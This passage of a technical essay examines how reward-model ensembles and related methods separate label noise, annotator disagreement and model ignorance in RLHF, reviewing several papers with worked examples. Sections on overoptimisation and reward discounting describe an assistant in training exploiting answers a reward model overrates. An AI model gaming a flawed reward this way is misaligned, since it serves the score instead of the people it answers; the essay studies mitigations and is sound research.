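| Try unfamiliar inputs | The spread grows where the errors grow | The spread stays flat while errors grow, or grows on inputs the models handle well |
| Vary the noise and the amount of data separately | Each estimate responds only to its own cause | Both estimates move together |

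### Comparing spread with known errors

One label per pair is not enough for the first test. If 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, a model that predicts 60% is correct, yet 40% of labels will contradict it. A developer could collect 100 labels for each test pair, which would estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points. Replacing the annotators with a program whose probabilities are known is cheaper.

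Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble spread tracks ignorance in 2022, using models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. The task was to pick the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They trained one model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons. If the oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, they drew a label that favoured it with 70% probability, so they knew the noise in every label exactly. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and measured each error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

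The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. It would be 1 if spread and error put the pairs in the same order, and 0 if they were unrelated. Training each member on its own resample of the labels made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from the trend and suggested that thousands of members might be enough.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even a perfect spread wouldn't reach 1. The spread gives only the typical size of an error, and any particular error may be much smaller. Suppose half the pairs have a typical error of 5 percentage points and the other half 10, the errors follow a bell curve, and the spread is exactly right for every pair. The rank correlation would be only about 0.35. With typical errors of 1 and 10 points, it would be about 0.76. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the spread is poor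 or that the pairs are about equally hard.

The choice of scales probably lowered the score too. The spread was a variance in probability, which tends to be larger for evenly split pairs. Kullback–Leibler divergence instead gives more weight to errors on lopsided pairs, counting an error of one percentage point about five times as heavily on a 95–5 pair as on a 60–40 pair. A fairer test would group pairs by spread and check the size of the errors in each group. Where the spread is 5 points, the typical error should be about 5 points.

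The oracle also makes the test easier in one respect. It is a model reading the same text, so another model can probably learn its preferences more easily than people's.

A second experiment, with real human labels, gives more reason to doubt the ensemble. The program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one to learn from, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with the largest spread gave no significant gain in accuracy over choosing at random. Neither did choosing the one with a prediction closest to 50%. Gleave and Irving attribute this second result to noise, which varied so much between comparisons that it could mask ignorance. They also acknowledge that the task was narrow. If all the comparisons were about equally informative, no method could have beaten random choice by much.

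Gleave and Irving blamed the similarity of ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest this would increase disagreement, but more disagreement helps only if it occurs where the members are wrong. Their ensemble members all overrated lists despite having different pretraining seeds.

### Ten heads on one frozen model

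In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) interpret disagreement between ensemble members more favourably. They trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma, on about 50,000 preference pairs and stopped early. They then added nine more output layers, or heads, and trained all ten with the rest of the model frozen. On RewardBench, the ten heads' rewards for a preferred response typically had a variance above 3.

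Because an arbitrary constant in each head's scores could produce this result, Banerjee and colleagues also checked the margins between preferred and rejected responses. These varied substantially as well. They conclude that the disagreement "reflects meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise."

The check on margins rules out constant offsets, but ten untrained heads with random weights would pass it too. The actual heads trained for only about 2,060 steps, at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and then declined. With this optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so each weight probably moved by about 0.01 at most in total. Starting weights in a layer of this size are typically about 0.01 to 0.02, so much of the disagreement between heads could be left over from the random start.

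All ten heads used the same features from the frozen model, so their disagreement also could not reflect anything the model had failed to represent. To show that this disagreement was meaningful, Banerjee and colleagues would have needed to compare it with the heads' errors.

### What RewardUQ measures

Published in February 2026, *RewardUQ* is a much broader comparison. It covers four methods:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model
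- an ensemble of low-rank adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each run
- a Bayesian linear layer on a frozen language model (the weighted-sum method described earlier)

The starting models were Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The three training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

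Every method gives each response a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and CT and CF of these are confident, then:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

For example, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs and is confident about 48 of its correct answers and 4 of its mistakes. It scores 48/84 − 4/36 = 0.46.

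The Bayesian linear layer scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size affected scores the most. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it was already a reward model. They did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from an ordinary Qwen 3. The gains from increasing model size diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

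These scores help in choosing a starting model, but they don't show whether spread tracks ignorance, because the benchmark records only one preferred response per pair, not how people split. Suppose a model has learned that people split 60–40 on the necklace pair and puts the short answer 0.405 ahead, with a range of 0.1 either side of each reward. The ranges don't overlap, so the prediction is confident. If the benchmark's label favours the long answer, this is scored as a confident mistake, although the model has the pool's split exactly right.

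The calibration results leave the same gap. For the two Qwen 3 sizes that *RewardUQ* examines closely, predicted probabilities differed from actual win rates by less than 0.1 on average. But the test set includes each pair in both orders, so a model that predicted 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated. Gleave and Irving also found their ensemble's overall probabilities well calibrated, even though its spread predicted its errors poorly.

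The error in the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. This measure counts only cases where the average win rate in a group of predictions falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would have zero error. A low error shows that the bounds are wide enough on average, but not that they are wider where epistemic uncertainty is higher.

### Flipping labels

A noise test changes the labels while keeping their number and the inputs the same. Suppose 200 people label a pair and split 95–5. The researcher then flips each label with a probability of 20%, so the split becomes:

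0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%

Making the labels noisier should raise the noise term p(1 − p) from about 0.05 to 0.18. Ignorance should barely change, since there are still 200 labels, but the measured change depends on the scale. For an ensemble trained on resampled labels, the mutual information stays at 0.0036 bits, the spread in probability doubles from 0.015 to 0.030, and the spread in margin falls from 0.32 to 0.17. A developer who looked only at margins would conclude that noisier labels had made the ensemble more certain.

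Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, ran a flipping test on a model they call PURM. Like the mean-and-variance models described earlier, it gives each response a bell curve of scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. They measure uncertainty by how much these curves overlap:

overlap = √( 2 s_A s_B / (s_A² + s_B²) ) × exp( −(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(s_A² + s_B²)) )

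Identical curves have an overlap of 1, and curves that are far apart have an overlap near 0. A response's uncertainty is the average overlap between its curve and those of many other responses.

Sun and colleagues retrained the model with different shares of the labels reversed. Its uncertainty rose as the share approached half and fell beyond that. A noise estimate should behave this way, because a dataset with every label reversed is as consistent as the original. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did not follow this pattern, and the researchers count that as a failure.

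The lack of a peak in ensemble spread when half the labels are reversed would be a failure only if the spread were supposed to measure noise. An estimate of ignorance should not peak there. The spread was also measured in raw rewards, which include an arbitrary constant for each ensemble member, so it is hard to know what pattern to expect.

PURM's result doesn't show that the standard deviations contain useful information. Conflicting labels push any reward model's scores closer together, which alone increases the overlap. With both standard deviations at 1, the overlap is 0.61 when the means are 2 apart and 0.98 when they are 0.4 apart. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same fixed standard deviation for every response would probably produce a similar rise and fall.

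### Do flipped labels resemble real disagreement?

Random flips resemble accidental mistakes. They are equally likely for every annotator and every pair of responses, much like the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

Differences in taste divide people much more on some pairs than on others. Flipping labels instead makes all pairs more alike, since flipping 20% of them turns a unanimous pair into an 80–20 one but leaves a 50–50 pair as it was. A model could therefore pass a flipping test by responding to the overall level of noise, without identifying which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues' reward models had trouble identifying those pairs.

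When each pair has only one label, flipping it makes it wrong, and every ensemble member trained on the pair gets the same wrong label.

Other changes to the labels would come closer to real disagreement, provided the dataset records who gave each label:

| Change to the labels | What it resembles | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip each label with a probability of 20% | Slips | More noise on every clear-cut pair, whoever is answering |
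| Reverse all the labels from 20% of annotators | A minority with opposite tastes | Much the same pooled split, but a model that uses annotators' identities can predict the reversals |
| For 40% of annotators, reverse labels only where the responses differ a lot in length | A dispute about length | More disagreement on those pairs and no change elsewhere |

Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled half their pairs by the opposite criterion, and their experiment is closer to the last row than to the first. But researchers who create disagreement artificially also choose how regular it is. Pairs with many real labels are still a better test, ideally with some repeat labels to show how much of the disagreement is stable.

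### Trying unfamiliar inputs

In a shift test, researchers train the ensemble on one kind of input and measure its spread on another. They also need to measure errors on the new inputs, because models sometimes do well on kinds of input they weren't trained on.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built URM, a reward model meant to measure both kinds of uncertainty. The HelpSteer2 dataset has separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. URM predicts a bell curve for each score, and the sum of the variances is its noise estimate. Three such models form an ensemble called URME, and one of its measures of ignorance is the largest gap between any two members' rewards.

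Lou and colleagues used multiplication questions with random numbers as unfamiliar inputs, such as 233 × 6124, answered with 1426892. The gap between ensemble members was much larger on these than on ordinary HelpSteer2 conversations. The ensemble passed this test, but the test was easy because a bare line of arithmetic looks nothing like a conversation. A chatbot developer is more likely to need a warning about a new topic written in a familiar style.

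They also checked uncertainty against accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts. Discarding the most uncertain predictions raised the accuracy of the rest, whether they measured uncertainty by URM's variance or URME's gap. Both measures are therefore useful as filters, but this result doesn't show which kind of uncertainty either one detects, because discarding the noisiest pairs would raise accuracy even if the models had nothing left to learn.

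Sun and colleagues compared PURM's uncertainty on RewardBench's chat questions with its uncertainty on five other datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on all five, while the ensemble's spread was about the same on all six.

One problem with this test is that PURM's score for a dataset is the average overlap between its responses. A collection of equally good answers therefore gets a high score even if the model judges every one correctly.

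The other problem is that unfamiliar subjects aren't necessarily difficult. PURM chose the right response on 96.3% of RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, but on 50.2% of its "Chat Hard" questions, which is no better than guessing. A good estimate of ignorance should therefore be higher on the Chat Hard questions than on the reasoning questions. Sun and colleagues compared uncertainty across subjects but didn't compare it with these accuracies.

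### Varying noise and data separately

An ensemble can pass the earlier tests with two estimates that are really the same number under different names. Catching this takes an experiment with two settings for the noise and two for the amount of data. For the pair that splits 95–5, the estimates should look like this:

| | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | Noise 0.05, ignorance 0.0036 bits | Noise 0.05, ignorance 0.00036 bits |
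| 20% of labels flipped | Noise 0.18, ignorance 0.0036 bits | Noise 0.18, ignorance 0.00036 bits |

The noise estimate should change only between rows, and the ignorance estimate only between columns. A reward model that has to generalise from similar pairs won't match these values exactly, but the pattern should be recognisable.

PURM can't produce this pattern because it has only one uncertainty score, which Sun and colleagues use for both noise and unfamiliar inputs. A high score might mean either, so a developer can't tell from it whether to collect more labels.

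URM's two estimates, the predicted variances and the gap between members, rose together on the multiplication questions. People have little reason to disagree about whether 233 × 6124 is 1426892, so the extra variance probably comes from the model's ignorance. Lou and colleagues recommend using the variance to detect unfamiliar inputs. That is sensible, but a variance that rises on unfamiliar inputs can't be read as a sign of disagreement between people.

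The training method can also stop a variance from measuring noise. In another version of URM, the model draws a score at random from its own bell curve and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the real score, R. On average the penalty is:

(μ − R)² + s²

The second term is smallest when s is zero, so training pushes the standard deviation down on every input, however much people disagree. In practice it fell to about 0.01. Lou and colleagues point this out and use a different loss when they need uncertainty estimates.

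### Evidence from image classifiers

The most thorough tests of whether the noise and ignorance estimates move separately come from image classification, where researchers have more data with many labels per item. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including ensembles, on ImageNet photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On a smaller image dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

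Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is legitimate. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so the models' epistemic uncertainty about them really is higher. The same could be true of preference data, if the prompts that divide people are also uncommon. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the rarity of ambiguous photographs explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

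Applied to choices between two responses, the formulas can produce such a correlation on their own. Suppose an ensemble has two members whose margins are always 1 apart, whatever the pair:

| Average margin | Members' predictions | Noise term | Variance between members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% and 62% | 0.235 | 0.0150 | 0.044 bits |
| 3 | 92% and 97% | 0.049 | 0.0005 | 0.008 bits |

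The ensemble members disagree equally about the reward margin in both rows, but both measures of ignorance fall along with the noise term. Across a whole dataset, this ensemble would rank pairs in the same order by ignorance as by noise.

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the uncertainty estimates with human disagreement, using photographs that several annotators had labelled. For almost every method, the best estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Some of that entropy presumably comes from accidental mislabelling, so it is an imperfect measure of how much people's judgments differ.

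They had more success with two unrelated estimates. One measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images, and the other came from an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities. The correlation between the two was 0.15. The distance measure detected corrupted photographs better than any other method and had no relation to human disagreement. Both results are what we would expect from an estimate of ignorance. However, it was the only method trained on the same kind and strength of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

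More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In 2026, Toure and Stephens added label noise to image classifiers and compared standard mutual information with their approximation to it. When they trained the whole network with a Bayesian method, the approximation reacted less to the noise than the standard measure did. When they started from a pretrained network, both measures were much worse at separating noise from ignorance. They conclude that how a network represents its uncertainty matters at least as much as which formula summarises it.

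Toure and Stephens also describe a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of noise and ignorance must be correlated. If so, a high correlation does not by itself show that a method fails, and the 0.78 to 0.99 range is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. De Jong and colleagues instead propose orthogonality as a criterion, which no current method fully meets. They too found that ensembles of pretrained networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty less well than networks trained from scratch.

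Both results come from classifiers, not reward models. But nearly all reward models start from a pretrained language model, so developers should expect the same weakness. They should run the two-by-two experiment on their own ensemble before treating its estimates of noise and ignorance as separate quantities.

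## Choosing a response to each source

Even a rough diagnosis is useful if it changes what the developer does next. Saravanan and colleagues' rule (denoise, personalise or query) covers noise, disagreement and indifference in the labels, but it has no action for a reward model that lacks data, so the table adds one.

| Main source of uncertainty | Responses that address it |
|---|---|
| Within-annotator noise | Average several labels, or fix the form or instructions that cause the noise |
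| Between-annotator disagreement | Keep the split in the training data, personalise, or choose a rule for combining the views and state it openly |
| Model ignorance | Collect labels on similar pairs, or act cautiously until they arrive |

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a developer must choose which necklace answer to send each person. Under the first policy, the developer sends everyone the short answer. Under the second, the developer asks each person once and always sends the answer they picked. Under the third, the developer uses repeat labels to estimate which answer each person usually prefers, and sends that one. The table shows the share of people who get the answer they would choose on the day they receive it.

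| Policy | Wavering pool | Mixed pool | Settled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The answer each person picked once | 52% | 64% | 100% |
| The answer each person usually prefers | 60% | 76% | 100% |

In the wavering pool, personalising from a single label is worse than not personalising. The 40% who happened to click the long answer keep getting it, although they would choose the short one 60% of the time. In the settled pool, treating the split as noise is a serious mistake, because a majority vote then sends the short answer to 40 people who never want it.

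Developers who mistake disagreement among annotators for ignorance waste money on extra labels, which make the estimate of the split more precise but don't make the annotators agree. Developers can also mistake a reward model's ignorance for disagreement. If the model gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred only because it was trained on programming questions rather than the topic at hand, a developer might build two versions of the assistant for two camps that don't exist.

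When a developer can't personalise, for example because every user has to get the same answer, they need a rule for combining people's differing preferences. The choice of rule can change which answer ranks highest. A standard reward model applies roughly the Borda count by default.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping the split by using a set of reward functions that divide on each pair in the same proportion as the annotators. About 60% of the functions would therefore score the short necklace answer higher. Each function then gets its own version of the assistant. The method doesn't require knowing who gave each label, but anonymous labels from the wavering pool and the settled pool look the same, so it would build a long-answer assistant for the wavering pool too.

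### Lail's test with dice

If the problem is ignorance, the developer has to decide which items to label next. Lail tested whether estimating ignorance helps with that decision, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as a judge that predicts how people will label an item.

The method counts the judge's prediction as a number of real labels. Suppose the judge predicts 60% for the short answer and its prediction counts as five labels, three of them for the short answer. If nine of ten real annotators also choose the short answer, the combined estimate is (3 + 9) / (5 + 10), or 80%. A regression on existing labels sets how many labels each prediction counts as, which Lail calls trust. Ignorance falls as trust and the number of labels increase, even if the labels are evenly split.

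The first experiment used 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge received a description of each die, which ranged from uninformative to strongly informative about its bias. The judge predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and the method added as many as ten real rolls. The table gives rank correlations with the true values.

| Estimate | Randomness of the die | Error in the prediction |
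|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The regression separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty well, and better than most of the image classifiers did. As Lail revealed more rolls, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. But the regression's input also included the category of each description, which was direct evidence of which predictions rested on good information, and preference data rarely include such evidence.

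The judge's stated confidence was unreliable, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice with no information and 15 for dice with strong information, where the predictions were nearly perfect.

### ChaosNLI and the tie with a simple rule

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method between zero and ten labels per pair and used each of several rules to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. The error for each pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

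| Rule for choosing pairs | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest estimated benefit from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking pairs by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty. Ranking by total uncertainty did no better than chance, probably because it favours pairs that people disagree about.

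However, labelling the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well (the gap was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). Lail explains that the regression gave nearly every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels. A pair's total evidence was therefore about five plus its number of labels, so ranking pairs by epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as counting their labels. The experiment supports considering how much data each item has, but it doesn't show that the method can recognise a kind of item on which the judge's epistemic uncertainty is unusually high.

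That ability matters more for reward models. Lail deliberately varied the label counts, but many preference datasets have about the same number of labels for every pair, and new pairs have none, so counting labels can't rank those pairs. Lail says that no public dataset has enough labels to score the result and also includes items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge.

The 15.0 also came from a different comparison than the one Lail had planned as the main result. The planned comparison tested a rule based on the benefit of one more label, and that rule's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive (4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4). The advantage of the ignorance ranking grew when each rule could choose a fifth of the pairs, but results at smaller budgets were inconclusive. ChaosNLI is about what sentences imply, not which response people prefer. People can disagree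 over an implication without having different tastes, so the gain may differ in size for preference labels.

### Buying labels for a chatbot

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies a similar idea during chatbot training. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 20 answers, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. Prompts with scattered votes go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest.

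With a small Qwen model, AERO used 31,500 labels and won 15.3% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The closest earlier method used 45,300 labels and won 14.2%. With a small Llama model, Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the same proportion of prompts to the labeller at random. Random selection did worse in all three runs, so the votes were useful for choosing prompts.

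However, the labeller was a reward model that always gives the same verdict on a given comparison, so the labels contained no noise or disagreement that could be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty in the ensemble's spread. With real human labels, Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from choosing comparisons by spread. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when the pretrained model is strong, which is another reason to include random choice in any such test.

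AERO also discards pairs classed as "intrinsically ambiguous". If the members agree, this means any pair with a predicted split between about 29–71 and 71–29, including the necklace pair. Discarding that pair avoids forcing a winner, but it also removes the views of both camps. The filter can also discard pairs that the members haven't learned about, because members that all predict 50% on an unfamiliar pair look the same as members that have learned of an even split. Switching the filter off made only a small difference, but the labeller in that test had no divided opinions, so the result can't show how much harm the filter would do with human labellers.

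### Learning the average and the spread separately

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a model for making this choice for each item. One part of the model learns the average preference, and another learns a proxy for how widely preferences vary. The two parts learn on separate paths to discourage the estimates from rising and falling together. A rule then uses the estimates to choose between "collect more annotators" and "preserve disagreement".

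The evidence is preliminary. On artificial data with known answers, the model ranked items by ignorance substantially better than a baseline did and could still rank them by disagreement. On a subset of HelpSteer3 chosen for its disagreement, the model's two estimates were much less correlated than the baseline's. This is encouraging, but low correlation doesn't show that either estimate is right, because two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. A simulation with held-out annotators gave results in the predicted direction, described in the paper as preliminary. A stronger test would collect new labels for items with high estimated ignorance and items with high estimated disagreement, then check that the labels improve predictions mainly for the first group.

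The rule also includes no response to noise. If people waver over an item, applying "preserve disagreement" would treat their wavering as a difference of opinion. Repeat labels would still be needed to prevent this.

### Lowering the reward where the ensemble disagrees

Collecting labels takes time, and meanwhile an assistant in training may find answers that the reward model overrates. Its scores keep rising while the real quality of its answers starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a cautious reward:

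cautious reward = average score − λ × variance of the members' scores

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also tested the ensemble's plain average and the lowest score from any member. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human annotators, and five smaller models were trained on its choices. These five used the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

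Picking the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers did not lead to overoptimisation with either cautious reward, with or without the reversed labels. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation when the reversed labels were included. With those labels, ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over the average single reward model.

It is less clear what the penalty was responding to. With reversed labels, the variance between members "starts much higher", before the assistant has learned to exploit anything. The number of labels and the prompts were the same, so the penalty responded to label noise. Some of that response is reasonable. If a quarter of labels are wrong, a label on an evenly balanced question carries about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so the members have less information to learn from. The arbitrary constants in raw scores could also have contributed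 to the variance.

The large reward model gave each answer a single score, and the reversed labels were mistakes, so no group of users lost anything when the assistant avoided a high-variance answer. The penalty's success in this experiment is therefore evidence about how it handles ignorance and noise, but provides very little evidence about how it handles annotators with conflicting preferences.

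### One formula for several kinds of caution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of these rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is a possible reward for the answer and E averages over the possibilities. RLHF uses β to control how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and Hahami and colleagues reuse it here for simplicity. The result approaches the average reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β).

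Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer 10 and two give it 0. The average is 8 and the variance is 16.

| β | Full formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −8 |

In the last row, the bell-curve version gives a score far below that of the most pessimistic member. Coste and colleagues used a similarly small β of 0.01 in some runs. The formula would then set λ at 50, but they report results with a λ of 0.1. The variance estimate is also typically off by about 71% with five members.

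Hahami and colleagues say that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty, but their formula can be applied to any distribution of rewards. An ensemble's distribution is supposed to represent ignorance, while the distribution from the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues includes disagreement between people. Hahami and colleagues offer their formula for both kinds of model, so the developer has to check which source the variance represents.

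### Penalising answers that people disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, penalises disagreement on purpose. With the settings in the main experiments, the formula is:

discounted value = average value / (1 + model spread + annotator spread)

Singha tested discounting by model spread and annotator spread with programs that move around a grid. Some squares are traps, which give a tempting reward but count against the true goal. An ordinary program hit traps 16.2 times on average in the final evaluation. Discounting by model spread alone reduced this to 4, by annotator spread alone to 9, and by both to about 0.

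The annotators were programs too, and Singha made one of them much more erratic at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere, so a wide spread among annotators was a warning sign by design. In the appendix's formulas, all three annotators report the true reward plus random noise, so the method's "disagreement" is noise. The experiment shows that discounting helps when annotators are least consistent about the worst options. It is unknown whether that holds for chatbot answers, and it seems doubtful when the dispute is about length.

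A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 60 people rate a detailed necklace answer 10 and 40 people rate it 4, while all 100 rate a bland answer 3, so everyone prefers the detailed answer. The detailed answer averages 7.6, with an annotator spread of 2.94. The bland answer has no spread, so its value stays at 3. The table shows the result of Singha's formula for the detailed answer, using the sampling error in the average as the model spread.

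| Labels | Model spread | Discounted for model spread only | Discounted for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 3.94 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 5.87 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 7.38 | 1.92 |

A penalty on epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the developer collects labels, and the detailed answer scores higher throughout. A penalty on disagreement makes the bland answer score higher no matter how many labels the developer collects, even though every person in the pool prefers the detailed one. An assistant trained with the disagreement penalty would learn to avoid anything that people like to different degrees.

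Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range that should contain the observed reward, then give less weight to answers with a wide range. In their motivating example, a user requests a brief tip, and a wordy answer scores 20 while a good one scores 8. The average for the group of answers is 9, so ordinary training would discourage the good answer and strongly encourage the wordy one.

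A wide range does not necessarily mean that the reward model is "confused", as Pan and colleagues interpret it. A range that contains most of the observed rewards will be wide wherever people's scores vary, and with unlimited data it would approach the true spread of those scores. The detailed necklace answer would have a wide range even if the model had learned the distribution of the pool's scores perfectly. The guarantee that the ranges are wide enough also assumes that new answers resemble the ones used for calibration. Training moves the assistant's answers away from those, and that is when a warning about ignorance matters most.

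A developer can check what is causing a penalty by collecting labels from new annotators on some of the answers it affects most, then retraining. If the penalty barely falls, a lack of labels is probably not the main cause.

There can still be good reasons to hold back an answer that divides people. The bottom-1% ranking that Siththaranjan and colleagues tried made their model prefer harmful answers less often. If a few annotators object because an answer is dangerous, their objection may deserve more weight than their small number would give it. That is a decision about whose objections should count and by how much, so the developer should state it openly as a rule for combining views, rather than present it as caution about an uncertain reward model.

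## Whether any of the three is uncertainty about values

Developers who lower a reward where an ensemble disagrees usually want the assistant to be careful about things people might not want. They are concerned with value uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a person or group values, rather than about which label they would give. Noise, disagreement and model ignorance are all uncertainty about labels, and each relates to values differently.

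### How each source relates to values

Suppose Maria picks the short answer to the necklace question 60% of the time. She may care a great deal about saving time but find it hard to tell at a glance which answer would save her more. Her value is then clear, and the noise comes from applying it. Or she may never have cared how anyone answers questions about jewellery, so there is no value for the developer to be uncertain about. The variance of her next label is 0.24 in both cases. A preference she constructs on the spot lies somewhere between the two.

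Other evidence about Maria can help separate these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a real preference should stay the same over time and across wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. If Maria stops reading long answers halfway when she uses the assistant herself, she probably does value brevity, even if her labels are unsteady.

Disagreement is a fact about a group. A developer who knows that the settled pool splits 60–40 has nothing more to learn about what the group wants on this pair, but still has to choose a rule for combining its members' views.

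The developer doesn't know, however, which group a new user belongs to. In the mixed pool, there is a 60% chance that the user belongs to the group that usually picks the short answer, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the user's group. If the developer asks once, that probability rises to 80% if the user picks the short answer and falls to 30% if the user picks the long one. On average, one question reduces the uncertainty to 0.786 bits.

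This is uncertainty about what a person values, if stable choices reflect values. An ordinary ensemble doesn't measure it, because its members predict only the share of the annotator pool that prefers each response.

Of the three, model ignorance is the closest to what people usually mean by uncertainty about human values. But it is uncertainty about the labels a particular pool of annotators would give, and a developer who learned those labels perfectly might still be unsure what the annotators value.

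### The unlimited-labels test

Suppose the same annotators answered every possible comparison infinitely many times, the developer recorded who gave each answer, and the reward model could fit all the data. Every member of an ensemble would then predict the true share for every pair, so the spread would be zero. Ensemble spread therefore could not measure any doubt that remained.

| What the developer might not know | After unlimited labels |
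|---|---|
| What share of the pool would choose each response | Known |
| How often each annotator wavers, and how much annotators differ | Known |
| Which answer a wavering annotator will give next | Still uncertain, with known odds |
| Which camp a new user belongs to | Still uncertain until the user answers something |
| Whether the annotators resemble the assistant's users | Still uncertain |
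| Whether the annotators' choices match what they value | Still uncertain |

The last row matters most here, because it can hide a serious mistake behind labels that look excellent.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose someone asks whether a gold-plated necklace is safe for a person with a nickel allergy. One response says yes, because gold keeps the nickel away from the skin. The other says that plating can wear off and the metal underneath may contain nickel, and recommends asking the seller. The cautious response is right, but the annotators have a minute per comparison and no way to check.

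Suppose all the annotators value a correct answer at 4 and a wrong one at 0, and add 1 for a confident tone. They compare a confident response with a cautious one, knowing that exactly one is correct, and think there is a 75% chance that it is the confident one. They therefore value the confident response at 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4 and the cautious one at 0.25 × 4 = 1. With a margin of 3, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 95% of labels will favour the confident response. Suppose also that the cautious response is in fact the correct one. If the annotators knew this, they would value the confident response at 1 and the cautious one at 4. The margin would be −3, and only 5% of labels would favour the confident response.

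The developer would be wrong about what the annotators want, but nothing in the labels would show it. Two annotators would agree 91% of the time, and each would match their own earlier answer just as often. After 20,000 labels, an ensemble trained on resampled labels would have a spread of about 0.15 percentage points, so the developer would be almost certain about the labels.

A pool whose members don't care about accuracy and value a confident tone at 3 would also have a margin of 3, so it could produce the same labels. To distinguish the two pools, the developer could reveal the correct answer and ask again. The share choosing the confident response would drop to 5% in the pool that values accuracy and stay at 95% in the other.

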